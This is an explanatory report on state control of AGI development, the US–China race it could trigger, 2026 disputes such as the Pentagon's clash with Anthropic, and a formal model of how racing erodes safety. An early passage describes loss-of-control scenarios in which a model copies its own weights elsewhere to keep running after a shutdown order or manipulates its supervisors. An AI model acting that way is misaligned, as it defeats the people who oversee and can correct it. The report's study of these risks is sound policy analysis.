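# Nationalized AGI development, the arms race it could start, and the role of coalitions, AI Safety Institutes and summits

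## What is nationalized AGI development, and why is it linked to an arms race?

Nationalized AGI development means that a state, rather than a private company, owns or directly commands the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The term also covers a looser arrangement, "soft nationalization", in which the companies stay private but a government gains decisive influence over them through contracts, rules, shareholdings or privileged access. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a single project under direct government control as the extreme end of this range.

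Nationalizing AGI development could start an arms race because rival governments may see it as a weapons programme and hurry to build their own AGI with less care than they would otherwise take.

### The basic terms

A single system that could draft a merger contract, repair a bank's payment software and plan a clinical trial, each about as well as a professional, would come close to AGI. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can only play chess. Experts disagree about exactly what counts as AGI, which is one reason their forecasts of its arrival differ so much. Superintelligence (sometimes ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is well beyond AGI and would be far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Such a system might produce sound results in physics, medicine and military strategy faster than specialists could read them.

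A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. (A model is the trained program behind a product like ChatGPT.)

The main input to AGI development is compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run a model. Under an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, companies had to tell the US government about any planned training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips would take a little under four months. Work on this scale fills large buildings and uses a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide.

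Training an AI model produces a long list of numbers, the model weights. These are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. A thief who copied an American lab's secret weights could likewise run its model without paying to train it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may need their own government's help to stop determined states from stealing weights.

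Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Hastings-Woodhouse describes several ways this could happen. A model might copy its weights to machines elsewhere and keep running there after engineers order a shutdown, speed up AI research until people cannot keep up, or manipulate the staff who supervise it. Some people in the industry share this worry. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

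### The American government's "Super Intelligence"

Since September 2026 US officials have used an almost identical term, "Super Intelligence" or SI, for AI in general. President Trump signed an order on September 29 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with the new one, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order keeps the definition of AI in existing federal law, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. That definition includes spam filters and the software that recommends films on streaming services.

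According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy papers, but existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old one until they are amended. Trump also instructed his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence to Congress, so the meaning may change. Usage is mixed for now. Giella found both terms on the same State Department page, where officials call an economic-security initiative on AI supply chains their "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

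In print, two capitalized words usually signal the administration's sense, while people in the industry tend to write one lower-case word for AI beyond human ability. Listeners have no such clue. The difference matters a lot in diplomacy. Six days before the order, Kratsios argued at the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, and Wiley's summary of the speech uses "SI" throughout. Kratsios was talking about AI in general, but someone who took SI to mean machines far smarter than people would think he meant a distant special case.

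### Who builds advanced AI, and why governments care

Private companies do most AGI development, and most of the leading ones are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI). A few firms elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, also train large models. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that private development is unusual for a technology so strategically important. States took a leading part in developing nuclear weapons, space flight and telecommunications.

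Governments have several reasons to want a larger part in AGI development. The most immediate is AI's use in cyber operations, since a model that finds software flaws can help its user repair a power grid's control system or break into it. In June 2026, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In it, he rejected "overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledged that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and directs agencies to harden federal systems against such attacks.

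In biology, similarly, a model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may also help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Military officers already have to read more intelligence than they can absorb, and a staff that could analyse it, compare plans and direct drones at machine speed would have an obvious advantage. More speculatively, some writers expect superhuman hacking to threaten nuclear command systems. A country that could run millions of copies of a capable digital worker might also grow its economy far faster than its competitors and spend the proceeds on larger armed forces.

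Together, these prospects suggest to some people that the leader in AGI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union fell and left the United States without an equal. Nobody has shown that AGI would have this effect, but a government can act on the forecast without being sure of it.

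### How a state programme entered politics

The idea reached a wide audience on 4 June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI smarter than people, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI as early as 2027. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and a more or less voluntary merger of the labs.

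Aschenbrenner called this primarily a prediction, though he also argued for it. He thought that start-ups could not keep Chinese intelligence services from stealing model weights, and that no chief executive should personally command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also expected the hardest safety decisions to come in quick succession, rest on ambiguous evidence, and require something like a military chain of command. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the legal publication *Lawfare*, objected that Aschenbrenner's claims that AGI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

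Five months later the proposal appeared in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body of 12 members that advises Congress. The report was dated 19 November and approved unanimously. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

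The Commission recommended that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest grade in the American defence supply system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others. Neither measure would transfer a company to the state, and neither deals with safety. The government would hire the labs and give them priority for chips and equipment, which is closer to soft nationalization than to the wartime Manhattan Project.

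The Commission's definition of AGI is also odd. It begins with systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is how most people use the term, but then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. The Commission was therefore asking Congress to race towards something much more powerful, and harder to control, than the start of its definition suggests.

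Congress can ignore such advice, but the political mood favoured its premise, though not necessarily the programme itself. In February 2025, Axios (2025) reported that both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China and had little wish to regulate AI companies. That November, Trump issued an order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI in science. In the order's opening lines, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), he described the country as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI.

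### From state control to disaster

The most direct reply to the Commission is *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. It links state control to catastrophe through a series of steps, each of which motivates the next.

Suppose the US government gathers its leading labs into one secret programme. Chinese planners who believe that superintelligence would be militarily decisive would have to assume that the programme exists to build it. Secrecy would not do much to hide the programme, because they could still track the data centres' electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers. But they could not easily see how cautious the Americans were being or what they meant to do with the result, so prudent planners would assume the worst.

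That suspicion makes both sides hurry. If coming second means permanent subordination, neither side can accept it, and both will use AI to speed up AI research. Safety then suffers because six months of extra testing begins to look like six months given to the enemy, and because secrecy shuts out independent researchers who might have found the faults. Control methods that worked on one model may also fail on its more capable successor, and a race leaves little time to develop new ones.

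The race could end in an accident, in which the builders lose control of a system designed to be stronger than any army. It could also end in war, even before anyone has built a superintelligence. A government that expects to lose might use cyberattacks or missiles against its rival's data centres and chip factories while it still can, and the commentary also raises the possibility of a small nuclear strike. The precedent is the nuclear arms race that followed the American monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even.

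This argument is a prediction about what states would do, and people who dispute it mostly dispute one of two points. The first is whether superintelligence would be decisive. If it would not, a Chinese government has much less reason to panic, but an American government also has much less reason to race. Anyone who favors racing because the advantage would be so great has to accept that the rival will see that advantage too.

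The other is whether state control would make matters worse. Private labs already compete hard, and Aschenbrenner feared that commercial pressure would push all of them through the most dangerous period without stopping. He thought that a single national project with secure weights and a clear lead could use part of that lead to work on safety. Nationalization might therefore slow the race inside a country but speed up the race between countries, and it is hard to know which effect would be larger. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether governments should centralize AGI development, but warns that an incautious project could harm national security more than leaving things as they are.

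According to the AI Frontiers commentary, an arms race could be avoided, because both the United States and China would prefer that nobody raced, and each will race only if it believes the other is doing so. If a coalition of countries developed AGI together, some states that might otherwise suspect and hurry one another would be partners. An AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, is meant to maintain safety by finding dangerous faults early enough for developers and officials to act on them. At a summit, political leaders and company heads make public commitments, which give each of them some reason to expect restraint from the others.

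## What forms could state control take, and how close are the United States and China?

Neither the United States nor China has nationalized a frontier lab. Both governments have gained influence over their AI companies by smaller steps, and American officials took several of these steps in 2026.

### Five degrees of control

According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, American control will most likely grow in stages. The government would first gain visibility into the labs, then the power to set conditions on a model's release, and then a working partnership in which the labs serve defence and intelligence agencies. It would take over a lab only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. A government can also buy part of a company.

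Visibility means officials know what the labs are building and how dangerous it is. Biden's 2023 order aimed to provide this by requiring companies to report training runs, safety-test results and large clusters of chips. Since Trump revoked it, federal testing has been voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, evaluate their models. With visibility alone, officials could learn that a model is dangerous and still have no power to stop its release.

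Under conditional permission, the government decides whether a lab may release a model and to whom, much as the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a company may sell a drug. Anthropic has done something similar on its own with Mythos, its most capable model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave Mythos only to selected technology companies and organizations that maintain critical software. An analyst writing in The Cairo Review thinks Anthropic thereby conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too dangerous to sell like ordinary products. That goes a little far, because a company can agree that access to a model must be restricted and still want to control that access itself.

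Under operational integration, labs build or run models for the armed forces and spy agencies, often in secure facilities, and the government may claim priority for its own work. This has begun. Reports in early June 2026 suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and networks, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems. Anthropic has placed some of its engineers inside the agency.

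Under part ownership, the state holds shares in a company and sometimes gets votes or board seats. The Trump administration has taken about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies. Some of these stakes are "golden shares", which let the government veto certain company decisions.

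The last step is a full takeover, or nationalization in the strict sense. No American law provides for one, but a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. This looks more like contingency planning than policy.

A government does not have to take these steps in order. It could own shares in a lab without testing its models, or direct a lab's work without owning any part of the lab.

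### One project or many small measures

Aschenbrenner's chapter on "The Project" in Situational Awareness is the best-known account of how the United States might reach the top of this scale. He expected the mood in Washington to change suddenly, as it did over Covid in March 2020, when the country shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. In his scenario, an AI system hacks critical infrastructure or helps a novice make a bioweapon, or investigators discover that Chinese spies have penetrated the labs. Around 2026 or 2027, frightened officials start to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The labs, the large cloud companies and the government then form something like a joint venture, and the core research team of a few hundred people moves to a secure site.

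The researchers would not have to become government employees. Aschenbrenner compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build what the military orders. Once the most dangerous period had passed, he expected the labs to develop civilian products again, much as Boeing used its bomber technology to build the 707 airliner.

The researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke think a merged project is unlikely, and they regard total nationalization as a last resort. They expect the government to use many separate measures and to add more as its security worries grow, until regulation and nationalization become hard to tell apart. They call this process soft nationalization. They list thirteen groups of measures, each ranging from mild to severe. For example, officials could station inspectors in a lab, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission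 does at nuclear power plants, require advance approval of large training runs, forbid sales to certain customers, or appoint members of the board.

Their main reason is the size of the industry. When the Manhattan Project began, there was hardly any nuclear industry to buy out, but AI had already attracted more than a trillion dollars of private money and tens of thousands of workers when Cheng and Katzke wrote. Several leading labs also belong to much larger companies, so a government that wanted Google's lab would have to separate it from the rest of Google. If officials can satisfy their security concerns with contracts and rules, they have little reason to take over the labs.

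Events up to December 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's forecast better. No merger of the labs is in sight, and the government has gained influence in several unconnected ways. But Aschenbrenner's scenario depends on a shock that changes minds quickly, which could come as late as 2028, so a quiet period beforehand is only weak evidence against it. The two forecasts are similar in that both could leave the companies nominally private. They differ mainly on whether the labs would stop competing with one another. Under soft nationalization they would keep competing, with the government as an increasingly demanding customer and supervisor.

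### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

The first big test of 2026 was a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude models were already running in classified government systems, under terms the Pentagon had accepted that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. But in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if the company did not agree by that Friday.

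Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Act's powers vary greatly in strength. The mildest lets the government collect information from companies, and Biden relied on it for his reporting rules. Hegseth was probably threatening to use the Act's much stronger powers of compulsion.

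One of these is the priority power, which lets the government move its orders to the front of the queue. If the government applied it to Anthropic, Claude would process the Pentagon's requests before anyone else's. The "DX" rating that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AI goods is an example of this power. Officials use it regularly, including for software, and nobody in the dispute questioned it.

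Under the Act, a president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used this authority to ration copper and aluminium. Both Trump and Biden used it in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies. Presidents have otherwise made little use of allocation since the 1950s, so its limits are largely untested.

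Whether any of this applies to an AI model's safeguards depends on how they are implemented. Some are only restrictions in a contract. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without those restrictions, it could argue that the product had not changed, because the weights would be identical and only the terms of sale would differ. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells Claude to nobody without them, so the Pentagon would be ordering a new product.

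The Act does not clearly say that a president can make a company produce something it does not already sell. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have assumed that the president can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power plainly. A federal regulation also lets companies turn down orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein considers the outcome uncertain but thinks the broad wording of the allocation power helps the government.

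Other safeguards come from training and cannot be removed by editing a contract. A model trained to refuse certain military tasks will keep refusing until someone retrains it. An order to retrain Claude would look much more like an order for a new product, although the government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Courts have recently been reluctant to read ambiguous statutes as granting vast powers, and the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for this reason.

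The FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones is a partial precedent. A magistrate judge in New York refused to compel the company, but the FBI was relying on a weaker law, so the case doesn't settle much. An order to retrain might also violate the First Amendment if judges treated a lab's training decisions as speech, which is an open question.

The uncertainty may have helped Hegseth. A company that disobeys a valid order risks criminal penalties, so a threat that might hold up in court can be enough to change its behaviour. The Act's compulsory powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the extension in force during the dispute ran only through September 2026.

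### The supply-chain-risk label

Anthropic did not give way, and the Pentagon went from threatening to force it to supply its technology to excluding that technology. In letters dated March 3, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems. Rozenshtein had pointed out, when Hegseth was threatening both measures, that the designation is hard to reconcile with using the Defense Production Act, which is for goods the country badly needs.

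Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the department used two statutes and that Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on March 26. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the other designation while it considered the case, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

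The later rulings split the same way. In late August, Lin found the designation in her case unlawful, and wrote that national security was "not a blank check" for punishing the government's critics. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it dangerous, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse national security work. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, though Anthropic may seek further review.

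The outcome is mixed on the scale of control. The government could not make Anthropic change its terms, and it didn't take over anything. But it showed other labs what could happen if they refused, and several had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the deadline. Meanwhile the NSA, part of the same department, was reportedly using Anthropic's best model. The US government evidently does not follow a single policy as a customer, which makes a single project under unified command harder to imagine.

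### A voluntary review and the restriction of Fable 5

While the lawsuits continued, the White House worked on rules for releasing new models. It withdrew a reportedly stronger draft order in late May, and Trump signed a modified version on June 2. Besides the cybersecurity measures described earlier, the signed order invites labs to give the government access to advanced models for a 30-day review before public release. Officials test the models against classified benchmarks and keep the companies' information confidential. The order explicitly rejects licensing, so a lab can decline the review or release a model that did badly in it.

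It is less clear how voluntary this is in practice. Several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access and regular consultation before any major launch. A lab that depends on federal help with electricity, export permits and contracts has reason to comply.

The first real test came with Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 for the general public. The government directed that access to it be temporarily restricted, saying it had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. Officials gave no public evidence or details. According to press reports cited in The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business had alerted them to the problem. Anthropic said the flaw was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

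Fable 5 is the clearest American case of conditional permission so far. The government intervened without a licensing law, even though the developer had judged the model ready. It is still unclear which official has the authority to make such a decision or how a company could appeal it. Cloud companies also mattered more than most discussions of nationalization acknowledge. When a lab rents computers from Amazon, Amazon can see signs of misuse and knows whom to contact in Washington.

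If this pattern continues, state control will grow through improvised responses to emergencies. The analyst in The Cairo Review expects each dispute to strengthen the case for formal powers. That seems likely, although the government's retreat from its first draft order shows that opponents of regulation can also win.

### Shares in the labs

The idea of public ownership came partly from the industry. Lichtenberg reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for months before it became a public issue. On June 2, the day of Trump's order, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and give citizens dividends, voting rights and representation on company boards.

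Three days later Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and called the idea of a partnership "a beautiful thing". That morning David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had attacked Sanders's plan as nationalization that would fuse companies with the state. Stan noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public such shares.

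The proposals differ greatly in how much control they would give the government. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating a plan for leading AI companies to each give the government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42 billion at its June valuation of $850 billion, but a 5% shareholder can't normally tell a company what to do. A fund with half the stock, votes and board seats probably could, so Sanders's bill would come close to nationalization in practice, although its stated purpose is to share the profits of AI, not to direct its development.

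In a September 28 interview with *TIME*, published on October 1, Trump said no when asked whether he would nationalize the labs. Asked about taking shares in them, as the government had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." According to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5% stake, while Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic. No deal with either company had become public by early December, but the administration's other shareholdings suggest that it does not object to part ownership in principle.

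### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies promised to set up internal safety controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text notes that Congress might later turn these steps into law.

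The companies heavily influenced the accord's content. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarizes reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord and circulated the draft, with help from Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It was one page long and had no penalties or timetable. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

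*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the target dates set on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

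The accord gives the government almost no control. The auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, so officials may learn little from them. The choice of supervisors matters more, because national security officials will already be in charge of the promises if the government later wants to make them compulsory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and one of the vice-chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary who publicly insisted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk after a judge had ruled otherwise.

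### How China steers its companies

The Chinese state has far more power over private companies than the US government does, and it could probably nationalize its AI labs overnight, as many Americans assume. But the same power means that it rarely needs to, and The Cairo Review's analyst prefers the term "state steering".

Companies in China must register their models with regulators, and officials can use cybersecurity reviews and data rules to delay or change a product. The Communist Party also has its own channels into private firms. State bodies build large computing centres and decide who may use them, and they can direct state-owned companies to buy from one lab rather than another. If a start-up in Hangzhou had to register its chatbot, rented its chips from a state-backed data centre and sold mostly to state-owned banks, officials could change its plans with a few telephone calls,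 without owning any of its shares.

China's government is extending this system. Its fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, provides for model evaluation, national monitoring of computing capacity, and state purchase and leasing of computing services. The agency that oversees the central state-owned companies is pushing them to invest in compute and support open-source AI. Under its "AI Plus" policy, Beijing wants AI used throughout industry, public services and science, which is a much broader aim than a secret weapons programme would have.

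Open seizure could damage the leading Chinese labs, which depend on young engineers with other choices, contact with researchers abroad, and fierce competition among firms in several cities. If Beijing put a lab under a ministry, its best people might leave, and the rest would have to seek approval for decisions they now make quickly themselves. The lab might then fall behind even if it had first claim on the state's chips. Chinese policy documents reflect some awareness of this danger, as they emphasize better pay, freedom to move between companies and institutes, and support for private firms. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy.

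Official documents are better evidence of what Beijing wants people to believe than of what it would do in an emergency. Still, the economic reasoning holds whatever the leadership intends. The more immediate risk for Beijing is that it steers the labs too much, gradually slowing them down with reporting duties and political demands without anyone deciding to take them over.

### What could trigger a takeover

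A takeover would need unusual circumstances in either country. A Cairo Review analyst names several for each, and most have a counterpart in the other country.

| Kind of trigger | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capability | A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, strategic planning or autonomous research, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe | American or allied labs cross such a threshold while China depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's |
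| Loss of oversight | Officials learn too late about a major training run or jump in ability, or cannot evaluate it themselves | Leading labs use offshore computing clusters, foreign cloud services or foreign capital structures in ways Beijing will not accept |
| Indispensable labs | The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access and the right to override the developer | A lab or model becomes strategically indispensable and its owners resist state guidance |
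| Outside shock | A Chinese breakthrough, a major loophole in controls on compute abroad, or proof that a rival has combined frontier models with its military | A crisis over Taiwan, a military confrontation with the United States, or sanctions that threaten access to compute |
| Incident | A catastrophic cyberattack or biological event | Serious cyber or biological misuse, large-scale unrest, or political information that escapes censorship |

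Some of the conditions for a government takeover in the United States have already appeared in a weak form. Anthropic itself judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, and the Pentagon and the company disputed which of them could overrule the other. Neither event led to a takeover, which suggests that the threshold is high, or at least that officials still believe they can get what they need by other means.

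Even after a trigger, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing, more party involvement and direct instructions to managers, and would formally take over a company only if these measures failed. Each country's list of triggers also includes a breakthrough in the other, so one country's actions could set off the other's.

### Why a takeover might fail

The US government would have to pay for any lab it took over, because the Constitution requires fair compensation when the state takes private property. OpenAI alone was worth about $850 billion in June 2026, and investors would dispute the price. Courts would also have to decide who owns the intellectual property, who is liable for the models' errors, and what happens to the lab's contracts with cloud companies and customers. None of this would necessarily stop a determined president in an emergency, but it would take time, and frontier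 AI advances quickly.

The staff are a harder problem, because the state can buy a company and still lose the people who make it valuable. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former frontier-lab employee, describes how much depends on a few specialists. Labs have no fixed recipe for a leading model. Researchers must judge which experiments to trust, when a training run has gone wrong and which small settings matter, and much of the knowledge they rely on is not written down. Many of the most important people are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Meta hired stars from other labs with enormous pay packages but, when jhallard wrote in 2026, had still not caught up with the leaders.

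The essay then illustrates how coercion might unfold with a hypothetical continuation of the Anthropic dispute. The government first obtains an existing model, which is out of date within a few months. It then demands the newest model and finds that it refuses some military tasks because of its training. After a legal battle, the government forces the lab to retrain the model. The work takes twice as long as usual because the staff have stopped staying late, and three or four senior researchers resign.

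The lab next struggles to raise the money it has already promised to suppliers of compute, because investors see that the state might requisition what they are paying for. The government guarantees the lab's debts and asks for board seats and more classified work in return. Security clearances then divide the staff into those who may discuss a project with each other and those who may not. Customers leave for faster competitors, and the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

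This is a thought experiment, and jhallard chose a lab that resists at every stage. Another company might cooperate willingly, and the government could give it the chips and power it had withheld from the first lab. Researchers might also feel differently after an attack on the country. Many of the physicists at Los Alamos joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. The argument that a state depends on what researchers know will weaken if AI systems come to do most of the research, because a state that held the weights and the data centres would then need fewer people. The obstacles are therefore greatest for an early, unfriendly takeover and would be smallest when a government was most tempted to attempt one.

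### Where the two countries stand

The United States is at an early stage of soft nationalization. It has reached the third of the five steps, operational integration, but unevenly. Its agencies use frontier models for intelligence and military work, but government testing of new models is voluntary and the legal basis for restricting a release is unsettled. The government owns no known stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, and the president has ruled out nationalizing the labs.

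China is more firmly established than the United States on the first two steps, since its companies have to register their models and cannot easily defy a regulator. It also has more influence over who gets compute. It may be behind on the third step, because The Cairo Review's analyst finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas several American labs openly are. But China publishes little about its armed forces, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring, and American planners are unlikely to rely on it.

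## Why would national projects race, and why would racing make AI less safe?

National projects would race if each government thought that losing would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. The AI they built would be less safe because testing and repairing a model takes time, which a rival can use to get ahead. How much less safe it would be depends on how far ahead the leader is, how many projects there are, what the governments know about one another's projects, and how much each government minds losing.

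### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts these quantities into a simple mathematical model that researchers still use as a starting point.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

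A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Enmity may be below 1 even between bitter enemies. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the earth's atmosphere. Compton thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, so his enmity towards Nazi Germany was below 1.

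Suppose two competing teams know each other's capability, and one leads by an amount Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can finish first only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its AI would then work safely with probability just under s − Δ, so overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to the follower. If the follower stays behind instead, the leader's AI works safely with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. Staying behind is therefore worth s(1 − e).

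The follower gains by overtaking whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake. It therefore chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e),

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers, and the probability of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. It also holds for more than two teams, if Δ is the gap between the best two.

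With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.25, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8, which means a 20% risk of disaster. If enmity rises to 0.5, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. At an enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. The technology and the lead are the same in all three cases, and the leader never falls behind. It takes more risk as enmity rises because its rival would take more risk to overtake it.

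### The number of rivals and what they know

Nobody knows in advance how large the lead will be, so Armstrong and colleagues also average over many possible races. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). A high μ means that skill matters a lot and cutting corners gains a team little. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
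| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make disaster more likely here because they shrink the leading team's lead. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it.

More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to cut corners on safety to have any chance, and if every team happens to be weak, a reckless one will win. When all capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts corners if it sees a rival close behind. Teams that don't know how capable they are have less reason to do so, since they may already be ahead and would be adding risk needlessly.

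In some cases, though, knowing more lowers the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if it knows both teams' capabilities. Extra teams can also make the race slightly safer when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks to win.

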